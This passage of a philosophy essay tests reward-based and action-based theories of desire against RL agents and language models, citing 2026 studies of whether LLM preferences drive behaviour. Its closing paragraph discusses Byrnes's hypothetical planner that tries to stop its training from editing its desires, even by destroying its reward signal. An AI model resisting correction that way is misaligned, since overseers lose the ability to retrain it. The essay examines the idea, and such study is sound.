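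So a temporary block isn't a counterexample to the reward theory. But suppose a surgeon removes the organisation, so that nothing Nora perceives or thinks about tea can ever again contribute to a learning signal, and leaves the rest of her brain intact. She still puts the kettle on, goes to the shop when the tin is empty, enjoys the first sip and is annoyed when someone else has finished the milk. She is like Sinhababu's creatures, which act and feel joy but can't be conditioned, and the theory implies that she no longer wants tea.

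Schroeder could reply that no surgeon could do this, because in human brains the system that drives learning also helps to produce movement. That is probably true, but a theory of what desire is should also apply to beings with other brains. He could also say that Nora now has only an imitation of desire, like the liquid on Twin Earth that looks like water. However, we accept that the liquid isn't water because its hidden chemistry explains its behaviour. The organisation missing after Nora's operation explains nothing she does tonight.

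The opposite case is a creature that learns but can't move or feel. It can still have desires under learning-based theories. A simple version is an actor-critic agent with only one available action. Its policy always gives that action a probability of 1, so the factor 1 − π(A) in the actor's update is 0 and the policy never changes. The critic still learns, though. If the reward is 1 for sunshine and 0 for cloud, and sunshine always follows a red evening sky, the critic learns to assign a higher value to red skies than to grey ones.

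It is hard to find any desire in this agent. If we swapped the rewards, the critic would rate grey skies higher, and nothing else about the agent would change. The agent only predicts a number, and calling that number a reward gives us no reason to think the agent desires it.

A defender could require a richer kind of learning, such as the change that made rats' hearing more sensitive to a tone. Suppose the creature gets better at noticing sunshine each time it sees some. A creature that feared storms would also benefit from getting better at noticing them, so better perception doesn't show whether a creature wants what it perceives or dreads it. On Tan's own account of the difference, positive reinforcement puts a system in a better position to get what reinforced it, and negative reinforcement puts it in a better position to avoid it. That distinction has no clear meaning for a creature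 that can neither get nor avoid anything.

### The common-cause argument in an actor-critic agent

Neither case refutes Schroeder's argument about human beings, because that argument relies on evidence about the brain and not on intuitions about imaginary creatures. He argues that one structure normally causes both pleasure and voluntary action, that this structure produces a learning signal, and that desire is therefore the organisation underlying the signal. We can look for a similar structure in the standard agent by tracing causes through one step of the algorithm.

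The current state and the policy's preferences cause the action. The action and the environment cause the reward and the next state. The reward and the critic's two estimates cause the prediction error, which changes the critic's estimate and the actor's preferences. The changed preferences help cause later actions. If the designer adds a fading sum of errors to stand in for pleasure, the error changes that sum too.

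The premise about learning is more secure for actor-critic agents than for the brain, because the algorithm uses the prediction error only for learning, while scientists dispute what dopamine does. The premise that a single structure causes both the action and the other effects is false for these agents. The policy alone produces the current action, and the error affects action only through earlier changes to the policy.

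Two versions of the two-lever agent illustrate this. One gets a reward of 1 for pulling the left lever, and its actor has a step size of 1. The other gets a reward of 0.5, and its actor has a step size of 2. After a single left pull, their errors are 1 and 0.5, but both have a preference of 0.5 for left and −0.5 for right, so both have a 0.73 probability of pulling left next. Once we know the preferences, knowing the error doesn't help us predict the next pull.

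The prediction error changes both the actor and the critic, so it explains why the agent's inclination to pull left and its estimate of future reward rose together. This explanation holds even when there is no longer any error. The argument still supports a theory of how the agent acquires its inclinations, but not a theory of what they are.

Tan offers a way to resist this conclusion. Following Kripke and Putnam, Tan takes the essence of a kind to be whatever gives the deepest explanation of its typical properties. On this view, the error is essential because it explains why the policy has the preferences it has. But the reward function in turn explains the errors, and the designer's purposes explain the reward function, yet nobody would conclude that the agent's desires are in the designer.

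A designer could also repair the failed premise by building a different agent. Suppose the agent multiplies the policy's preferences by the critic's current estimate before choosing an action. With preferences of 0.5 and −0.5, the probability of pulling left is 0.88 if the estimate is 2, 0.73 if it is 1, and 0.5 if it is 0. In this agent, losing the critic disrupts action at once, somewhat as losing dopamine does in Parkinson's disease. But the common cause of the action and the error that follows would be the critic's estimate. This fits Pober's theory better than Schroeder's, because the received reward still comes too late to influence the action.

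Schroeder's stronger reply is that he doesn't need to find a common cause in the agent. Chemists can find out whether a liquid on another planet is water by testing it for H2O, without starting again from wetness and clarity. Likewise, if the human evidence has shown that desire is the organisation behind a reward signal, we only have to look for that organisation in the agent.

The human evidence fits two descriptions of desire. Desire might be the organisation behind a learning signal, or the organisation behind a signal that drives learning and also directly affects movement and pleasure. Both descriptions apply to the same structure in a healthy human brain, so studying healthy people can't show which one defines desire. Only the first could apply to the agent, because it doesn't require direct effects on movement and pleasure.

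We have reason to identify water with H2O because its molecular structure largely explains why it behaves as it does. A learning signal explains movement in the brain only because it is connected to the regions that control movement. The common-cause argument therefore gives no independent reason to treat learning as the essential role in an agent without those connections.

### Five responses and their prices

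There are at least five ways to respond. The table applies them to the imaginary creatures and to the standard agent. One of these creatures, the Weather Watcher, has feelings about sunshine but never learns from it.

| Response | Weather Watcher | Nora after the operation | Creature that only learns | Standard agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning is essential | No desires | Doesn't want tea | Has desires | Never in the policy, and elsewhere only if its own representations produce the reward |
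| Motivation is essential | No desires | Wants tea | No desires | In the policy, if anywhere |
| Desire is the typical cause of its familiar effects | Depends on the comparison group | Wants tea | Depends on the comparison group | No single state qualifies |
| Desire is a cluster of roles | Has some of the cluster | Has most of it | Has little or none | Has some of it |
| "Desire" covers two kinds | Neither kind | Only the kind that moves | Only the kind that teaches | Both kinds, in different components |

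One clear advantage of treating learning as essential is that it separates what an agent wants from how skilled it is. A chess beginner and a grandmaster both want to win and differ only in skill. Similarly, if an agent's desires depend on what rewards it, an untrained pole balancer and a trained one can want the same thing, and training improves the agent's ability to get it.

A drawback of this view is that desire no longer explains anything the agent is doing now. If the designer resets the two preferences to 0, the agent's desires are unchanged, but it chooses at random. We would need another word for whatever moves the policy, and if that word were "habit", even the agent's most skilful play would count as habit.

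Burdman adds that the reward theory heavily revises the ordinary concept of desire even for people, because it fits best with the view that no desire is ever conscious. He also finds it plausible to read the theory's basic machinery as showing that desires, as we ordinarily understand them, don't exist, because reward learning could work exactly as Schroeder describes even if they didn't.

If motivation is essential to desire, all the agent's desires are in its policy, and the critic only trains the policy. This view gives the best predictions of what the agent will do next. But it implies that the widow's desire about her husband is only a wish and that the Weather Watchers want nothing. It also implies that the agent can't learn in order to get what it wants, because before training it isn't inclined towards either lever.

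On this response, the agent's desires are also slow to change. In the devaluation test, the policy still favoured pressing after pellets had begun to punish the agent. If desire is in the policy, the agent still wanted to press as much as ever. A person who kept pressing after she stopped liking the pellets would probably say she was doing it out of habit.

Pober prefers to define desires as the typical causes of their familiar effects. On this definition, the man with his hand over the flame can want the pain to stop, because his state is of a type that usually makes people pull away. The definition also allows that paralysed people can have desires and that some desires never lead to action.

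But "typical" requires a comparison group. If we compare the agent only with copies of itself, no single state typically causes the action, the learning and anything like pleasure, so the agent has no desires. If we compare it with all learning creatures, including animals, the answer could depend on how many programs of each type are running. A company could then change what its agent wants by switching on a million copies of a different one. A defender could restrict the group to one species or design, but would have to justify the restriction without appealing to the answer it gives.

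### Desire as a cluster

Holistic theories require enough of the features of desire but treat no single one as essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two versions. In the functionalist version, a desire is an internal state that plays enough of the roles associated with desire. In the interpretationist version, it is a condition of the whole creature, which we ascribe when the creature's behaviour fits the pattern of desire well enough. The features include being disposed to act, to feel pleasure and to attend to reasons for getting the desired thing. Reward-based learning isn't on the list, presumably because the list consists of platitudes and few people associate learning with desire. An agent's learning would therefore count towards its having desires only if a philosopher added learning to the list.

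Burdman reaches a similar view by asking what makes a desire strong. He argues that strength has several dimensions, and that none is privileged except for practical purposes. They include how intensely a person feels the desire, how much it moves her to act, how much it shapes her learning, how long it persists despite discouragement, and how often it comes back. The reward theory captures the learning dimension.

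These dimensions don't always vary together. Burdman describes a psychiatrist who feels strongly attracted to a patient but has stronger desires to do right and keep her career. He also cites a finding that smokers report more craving when they expect a chance to smoke soon. The expectation seems to make the desire more pressing but not stronger. Someone who wants a distant war to end may think about it many times a day without feeling inclined to act, because she believes nothing she did would help.

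Dimensions of strength can diverge in artificial agents too. Suppose there are two copies of the two-lever agent after its two left pulls, each with a critic's estimate of 0.75 and a 0.78 probability of pulling left. One critic then gets a step size of 1 and the other a step size of 0.1. If both levers stop giving reward and each agent happens to pull left four times in a row, the agent with the fast critic still pulls left with a probability of 0.72, while the other's probability falls to 0.40. The fast critic's estimate drops to zero after one unrewarded pull, so later failures produce no error and leave the policy unchanged. The two agents started with the same inclination and reward history, but one inclination was much more persistent.

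Burdman's claim is about the strength of desires, but he thinks a pluralist theory of desire itself is also plausible. He compares desires with emotions, which many theorists now see as sets of feelings, evaluations and motivations with no single essence. If he is right, we don't have to choose one role and can describe an agent by the dimensions of desire it has.

Cluster theories face a more serious problem than the usual complaint that "enough" is vague, since "bald" and "tall" are vague too and we manage with them. The problem is that the roles in an agent may not concern the same outcome. A person who wants tea seeks tea, enjoys it and learns from it, but in the devaluation test the policy favours pressing for pellets while the critic rates pellets as bad. Adding up the roles would give the agent part of a desire for pellets and part of an aversion to them, which describes it less well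 than naming the two components separately. So a cluster theory works best when the roles concern one object, as they usually do in animals.

### Desire as two kinds

The remaining response is that "desire" covers two kinds, as "jade" covers two minerals. One kind moves an agent towards outcomes, and the other makes the agent learn from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wayne Davis and Joel Marks divided the concept in a related way in 1986, arguing that true desires are only some of the states that can motivate people.

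This division suits the standard agent. We can say without contradiction that the agent's policy still favours pressing although its rewards now count against it, because the two claims are about different things. The division also explains why the imaginary cases are so hard to settle. After the operation, Nora has the kind of desire that moves her to act, and a creature that only learns may have the kind that drives learning, so there is reason to say that each has desires.

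Splitting desire into two kinds has greater drawbacks when applied to people. Under a rule that Griffiths applied to "emotion" and Pober accepts, scientists must drop a term that turns out to cover two kinds. Psychologists would therefore have to replace "desire" with two new terms, although jewellers still use "jade" for two different minerals. The two kinds also leave out the Weather Watchers, who neither act nor learn but still seem to want sunshine. Including them would require a third kind, based on pleasure, and each added kind brings the account closer to a cluster theory with its parts listed separately.

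The comparison with jade also exaggerates how separate the parts of desire are. Jade's two minerals form independently, and we learn little about one by studying the other. In an actor-critic agent, the reward trains the policy, so someone who knows the reward can often predict what a well-trained policy will pursue. The policy may still not match the reward if training stops too early or the designer changes the reward afterwards.

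For the standard agent, splitting desire into separate parts still seems the least problematic of the five responses, because we don't have to choose which component's object the agent really wants. The case for splitting is much weaker in humans, because dopamine is involved in both movement and learning, and people usually learn from the same things that motivate them.

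## What happens to desire in agents without a critic or after training ends?

Theories of desire conflict over the standard actor-critic agent because one component chooses its actions and others produce its learning signal. Some other agents use the same numbers for predicting and choosing, some have no critic, and some look ahead before every choice. Most language models that people talk to have stopped learning by the time anyone uses them. The implications of the original reward theory, the revised theory and the action-based theory change with each design.

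### One set of numbers that predicts and chooses

A Q-learning agent stores an action-value, Q(S,A), for each action in each state. It estimates the return from taking action A in state S and choosing the best available actions afterwards. The agent repeats four steps:

1. Compare the action-values for the current state S and take the action with the highest one, apart from an occasional random choice to keep exploring.
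2. Receive the reward R and the next state S′.
3. Compute the error: δ = R + γ × (the highest action-value in S′) − Q(S,A).
4. Update the estimate: Q(S,A) ← Q(S,A) + (step size) × δ.

Suppose a Q-learning agent faces the two levers, with rewards of 1 for left and 0 for right, and a step size of 0.5. After two left pulls, its estimate for left is 0.75, the same as the critic's in the actor-critic agent. But the Q-learning agent also uses this estimate to choose a lever. If the designer changes it to −1, the agent will pull the right lever the next time it chooses without exploring. The same edit to the critic would not affect the actor-critic agent's next pull.

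Pober's timing argument therefore applies to this agent, and the agent also shows how one state can resemble both a belief and a desire. Suppose the designer adds 1,000 to both action-values. The agent still prefers left, but the next time it pulls left, the error is 1 − 1,000.75 = −999.75, and the estimate for left falls to about 501. The estimate for right is still 1,000, so the agent now prefers right. The same edit to the actor's preferences would not cause this reversal, because they are not predictions and so cannot turn out to be wrong.

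Like the critic's estimates, though, action-values don't specify what the agent is waiting for, so it is still hard to identify what the agent wants under the revised theory. The original theory's conclusion doesn't change, because the reward still comes from the environment.

*SAPO* (2026) introduces a method for training language models on long tasks. It describes a looser merger, in which one network contains the policy, the state-values and the action-values. The network's predictions and choices may still be different outputs, but they depend on shared parameters, so deleting the critic, as we did with the two-lever agent, could damage the policy.

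### Training without a critic

Many developers of language models have dropped the critic altogether. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. An older training method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses a critic to estimate the reward that an unfinished answer will earn. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the average of several finished answers instead. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the procedure:

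1. Sample a group of answers to the same question from the policy.
2. Give each answer a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.
4. Use the result as the advantage of every token in that answer, so that tokens in better answers become more probable and tokens in worse answers less probable.

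If one of four answers is correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If three are correct, each correct answer gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four are correct, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the rewards. The group average therefore acts as a baseline, much like the critic in the two-lever agent.

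According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO keeps the rest of PPO, including its limit on how far one update can move the policy and its penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model.

GRPO is very common, at least among models whose developers publish their methods. Wolfe writes in *GRPO++* that developers have used it to train most open-source reasoning models, and *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on language models for mobile networks, calls it the de facto choice for training models to reason. One reason is that GRPO has no critic. A critic can be about as large as the policy, so removing it can save roughly half the memory.

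Developers of models for long tasks have been returning to critics, though. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Z.ai trained its earlier GLM models with GRPO but switched to PPO for GLM-5.2. The new tasks ran so long that its team had to cut attempts into pieces, which were hard to average. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar reason for using PPO to train a coding model and adds two more. A critic can use information the policy doesn't have, such as test results, and can help penalise a single bad step without penalising the whole attempt.

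*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compares PPO and GRPO directly. PPO generally did better when each update used few samples, while GRPO often matched or overtook it with larger samples.

GRPO creates a problem for the revised theory because no component of the algorithm predicts reward. The algorithm calculates the group average only after all the answers are finished and doesn't use it after the update, so the average isn't an expectation of reward. The revised theory therefore implies that a policy trained with GRPO has no desires, unless the network has come to encode predictions of its own success for some other reason. PPO does train a critic to predict reward, so under the theory a policy might have desires while it is being trained with PPO.

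The revised theory is about how an agent works inside, and two agents can behave alike while working differently. The theory can therefore allow a model's desires to depend on whether its developer had enough compute for larger samples. This seems odd, but it isn't a strong objection on its own. A more serious objection is that the critic in PPO doesn't choose the words either, so the timing argument gives no reason to prefer the model that has a critic.

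### Agents that look ahead

MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and video games, consults its predictions whenever it chooses a move. Roughly, it works like this:

1. It turns what it observes into an internal state.
2. From there, it simulates many sequences of actions. A learned model predicts the reward at each step and the next internal state, and a value function rates the state where each sequence stops.
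3. It scores each available action by adding the predicted rewards along the simulated paths to the discounted value at their ends. A policy network suggests which actions are worth simulating.
4. It selects a move according to how often the search tried each one, which favours moves with high scores.

Suppose the left lever leads to a room rated 1 and the right lever to a room rated 0, with γ at 0.9 and no immediate reward. An agent that looks one step ahead scores left at 0.9 and right at 0, so it chooses left. If the designer swaps the two ratings, this agent chooses right on its next move. A standard actor-critic agent would keep choosing left until prediction errors had changed its policy.

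Some people who work on AI alignment conclude that MuZero's search "wants" plans that its own value function scores highly, which they distinguish from wanting reward. The distinction seems right, though the scores also include predicted rewards. If the designer changed the real reward function and switched learning off, MuZero would still choose the moves that its old predictions favoured.

Dreamer also has a learned model, but it uses the model to generate imagined sequences of events and trains an actor and a critic on them. When it acts in its real environment, the actor chooses without any search, so the timing argument applies to Dreamer much as it does to the standard agent. Dreamer could still do better in the devaluation test, because after some bad pellets it could train on imagined lever presses and change its policy before pressing again.

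### Byrnes's demon

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines an agent that starts out with no desires, and a little demon inside its head that edits its desires. The agent stands for the planner with its world model and learned values, and the demon stands for the learning rule.

The demon compares how much the agent desires something with the reward that follows. If the agent gave a situation 10 points of desire and the reward is −5, the demon lowers the score of whatever the agent was thinking about. The demon doesn't understand the world or what the desires mean. Together, the agent and demon tend to maximise reward, but the agent itself pursues whatever its learned values favour.

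Byrnes uses this picture to explain why a planner need not want reward. Suppose a child learns that eating candy predicts a reward of 1. Later she learns that certain signals in her brain predict the same reward. Candy already predicts the full reward, so the prediction error is 1 − 1 = 0 and the demon makes no edit. She still wants candy and doesn't come to want the brain signals. Timing matters too, because the demon mainly credits whatever came slightly before the error. Byrnes still thinks that a planner might acquire some desire for reward, alongside its other desires.

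This account agrees with Pober that Marge did not desire frog legs until she learned to value them. It also fills a gap in the revised theory, because a planner's values attach to items in its world model, so it can represent the pellet that the lever produces as well as the reward that follows. The belief version of the action-based theory applies to planners too, because a planner is ready to use whatever means its model predicts will work.

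Byrnes also describes a variation that might satisfy the original theory. He thinks parts of the brain learn to predict a plan's bodily consequences, such as how much salt it will provide, and the hypothalamus and brainstem then determine how good those consequences are at the moment. Suppose a plan to eat a cracker has a predicted salt content of 0.8. If the body is short of salt, each unit might be worth 1, giving the plan a reward of 0.8. If the body has too much, each unit might be worth −0.5, giving a reward of −0.4. In this design, the agent's own thought of the cracker helps produce the reward signal, as Schroeder's definition requires.

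His definition of desire is harder to accept. He counts as a desire anything that leads an agent to do one thing rather than another when it is considering both. If someone says that she exercised although she didn't want to, he replies that she must have found a way of thinking about exercise that made it desirable. He admits that this is almost a tautology. The definition is useful for describing an algorithm, but it doesn't distinguish wanting to do something from doing it reluctantly or out of habit.

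### Policies that no longer learn

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, describes four networks involved in training a language model with PPO: the policy, a reward model that scores its outputs, a value function, and a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The frozen copy is used to penalise the policy for changing too much. After training, users normally interact with the policy alone.

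If the policy and the reward model counted as one agent during training, that agent could have had desires on the original theory. But the released model contains no reward model, so it is like Nora after the operation. If the developer only paused learning and left the reward model running, the system would be more like Nora on the mild drug.

Language models adapt within a conversation because they take the earlier text into account. This adaptation wouldn't restore desire on the original theory, since Schroeder defines reinforcement by changes in the strength of connections, and ordinary use leaves the parameters unchanged. A model whose developer left reward learning on after release could have desires on that theory, if its own representations helped to produce the reward.

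Freezing affects other designs less. A frozen Q-learning agent keeps its action-values, and a frozen planner keeps its value function, because they need these to choose actions. Both therefore still predict reward, which is the basis for desire on the revised theory. But their predictions can no longer improve. If the designer swaps the rewards of the two levers, the frozen Q-learning agent will keep pulling left and predicting 0.75. Pober's longer definition also mentions a learning signal, so on a strict reading, no frozen agent of any kind has desires.

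A common argument on alignment forums implies that freezing a policy makes little difference to it, because the policy never "gets" the reward even during training. The training procedure uses the reward only after the policy has produced its output, and a critic or baseline affects only the size and direction of the resulting update. Others reply that actors and critics often share parameters, so what the critic learns about reward also shapes the network that acts. That is true, but training shapes the policy whether or not they share parameters, and it doesn't follow that the policy receives the reward while it is choosing.

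One kind of model, the Decision Transformer, does receive reward as an input. It learns from records of past behaviour to predict the next action, given the situation and the total reward still to come. To use it, someone enters a target total, and the model produces actions of the sort that led to that total in the records. A low target tends to produce poor play. The target works more like an instruction than like something the model wants, so receiving reward as an input isn't enough for desire.

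To test the theories, suppose a developer copies a policy during training, releases one copy, and continues to train the other. Until the next update, the two copies will give identical answers to any prompt if they get the same random draws. On the original theory, only the copy still connected to the reward model could be part of something with desires, even though that connection does not affect either copy's present answers.

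### Do language models work for what they prefer?

On the action-based theory, a frozen language model's desires, if it has any, are in its policy. We could try to identify them by asking the model to choose between outcomes. But on the belief version of the theory, a model that prefers an outcome should also act to bring it about.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* with seven language models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first had each model choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals, and political policies. A ranking fitted to some of the choices predicted the others with 94 percent accuracy on average, so the stated preferences were highly consistent.

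The researchers then gave the models four writing tasks: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged the two texts without seeing the outcomes, and the majority decided. This gave 8,400 comparisons.

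Zhou and Ackerman also changed other parts of the prompt to check that the models could write better or worse on demand and that the judges would detect the difference.

| Text expected to win | Text it competed with | Share of wins, ignoring ties | Clear effect in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for a preferred outcome | Written for a dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 model-task pairs |
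| Prompt urged maximum effort | Same prompt without the plea | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| Model told it was "world-class" | Model told it was "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

Texts written for harmful outcomes, such as research into weapons, won only 40.5 percent of the time against texts with no stated outcome, so the competition story could affect the quality of the writing. But the models wrote no better for preferred outcomes, even when the gap between the two outcomes was larger or the prize was saving 1,000 lives. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

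Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences aren't desires that motivate the models the way similar preferences motivate animals, and that apparently misaligned preferences aren't necessarily a safety concern. The result is convincing for the tested prompts, because the confidence interval for the main comparison (48.7 to 53.6 percent) allows a small effect but not one as large as a plea for effort produces. But they didn't test the latest frontier models or include a human comparison group. A human group would help because many people who prefer pandas to cockroaches might not write a better essay about bike lanes to save the pandas.

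In a discussion of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post that summarises the work, one reader objected that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. Ackerman replied that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same scenario and did change the writing, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. This is a good reply, but a model might be trained to react to mentions of weapons whether or not it takes the scenario seriously.

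In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured five frontier models' preferences among 72 entities, then asked the models in separate conversations which of two entities a user should donate to. The models' advice followed their preferences almost exactly, and they refused more often to give advice about entities they liked less. On a reading test where correct answers would earn donations for an entity, two models did slightly better for preferred entities, one did slightly worse and two showed no effect. The researchers found no effect on complex tasks with tools.

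*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models' preferences also failed to carry over to strategic games. The models gave less weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when they played than when researchers asked them directly.

The best evidence on the other side comes from an exploratory experiment by Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*. They told models to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. The models tried more often for recipients they said they liked, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about fifteen recipients, the lower correlations could be due to chance. Still, these models are newer than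 most of Zhou and Ackerman's, and persistence may be a better measure of motivation than essay quality.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked older models how motivated they were to do various tasks. The answers predicted which tasks the models chose and correlated moderately with how well the models did. Ackerman suggests that a model's reported liking for a task may be a prediction of how well it will do. That would explain the correlation with performance, but the explanation wouldn't apply to Zhou and Ackerman's design, which kept the task fixed and varied only the outcome.

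Studying a model's internals may eventually help settle what motivates it. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* identifies a direction in the internal activity of two models that tracks which tasks they will choose. In one of them, Gemma-3-27B, pushing the activity along this direction changes the choices. A state like this is a better candidate for a desire than a stated ranking because it affects what the frozen model does, although choosing a task falls short of working towards an outcome.

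### Where each theory puts the desire

The table applies the theories to each design, during training and after it.

| Design | Original reward theory | Revised reward theory | Action-based theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic agent, learning | Only if its own representations produce the reward | In the critic, though the critic doesn't choose | In the policy on the function version, nowhere on the belief version |
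| Q-learning agent, learning | Only if its own representations produce the reward | In the action-values | In the action-values on the function version, nowhere on the belief version |
| Language model in GRPO training | In the policy and reward model together, if they form one agent | Nowhere, unless the policy encodes predictions of reward | In the policy, if it works towards outcomes |
| Planner such as MuZero, learning | Only if its own representations produce the reward | In the value function and world model | In the value function and world model, on both versions |
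| Frozen policy | Nowhere | Nowhere, unless the policy encodes predictions of reward | In the policy, as before freezing |
| Frozen Q-learning agent or planner | Nowhere, if freezing removes the reward signal | Where it was before, unless desire needs a working learning signal | Where it was before |

Only the original theory implies that an agent loses all its desires when the reward signal is removed. A defender can reply that this is not a flaw, because dispositions can disappear without any visible change, as when someone cuts the wire to a lamp that is already off. On this view, a frozen policy is like a recording of someone who had desires, and it can produce the right behaviour long after the agent has stopped wanting the result.

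That seems acceptable for the two-lever agent, whose frozen preferences already looked like a habit. It is much less plausible for a frozen planner, which can search for another route if someone blocks its usual one and can reject a plan whose consequences its value function rates badly. Calling this a habit would obscure the difference between the planner and the man who keeps reaching for his old light switch.

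The original theory also has trouble meeting Arpaly and Schroeder's own standard that a natural kind should be useful to scientists. To predict a frozen planner's next move, a scientist needs its values and its world model. Knowing that the reward signal is gone helps the scientist predict only that the planner won't learn from the result.

Byrnes expects that a planner that understood its own training would, by default, try to stop the demon from editing its desires, because edited desires would lead it away from what it now wants. Similarly, he wouldn't mind if his brain gradually changed his favourite ice cream, but he would mind very much if it made him stop loving his children. The difficulty is sharper if such a planner succeeds by destroying its reward signal. The original theory then implies that it has lost every desire it was trying to protect, and that it should have kept the signal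 and blocked only the changes. It seems more natural to say that the planner still wants exactly what it wanted before, but can no longer learn to want anything else.
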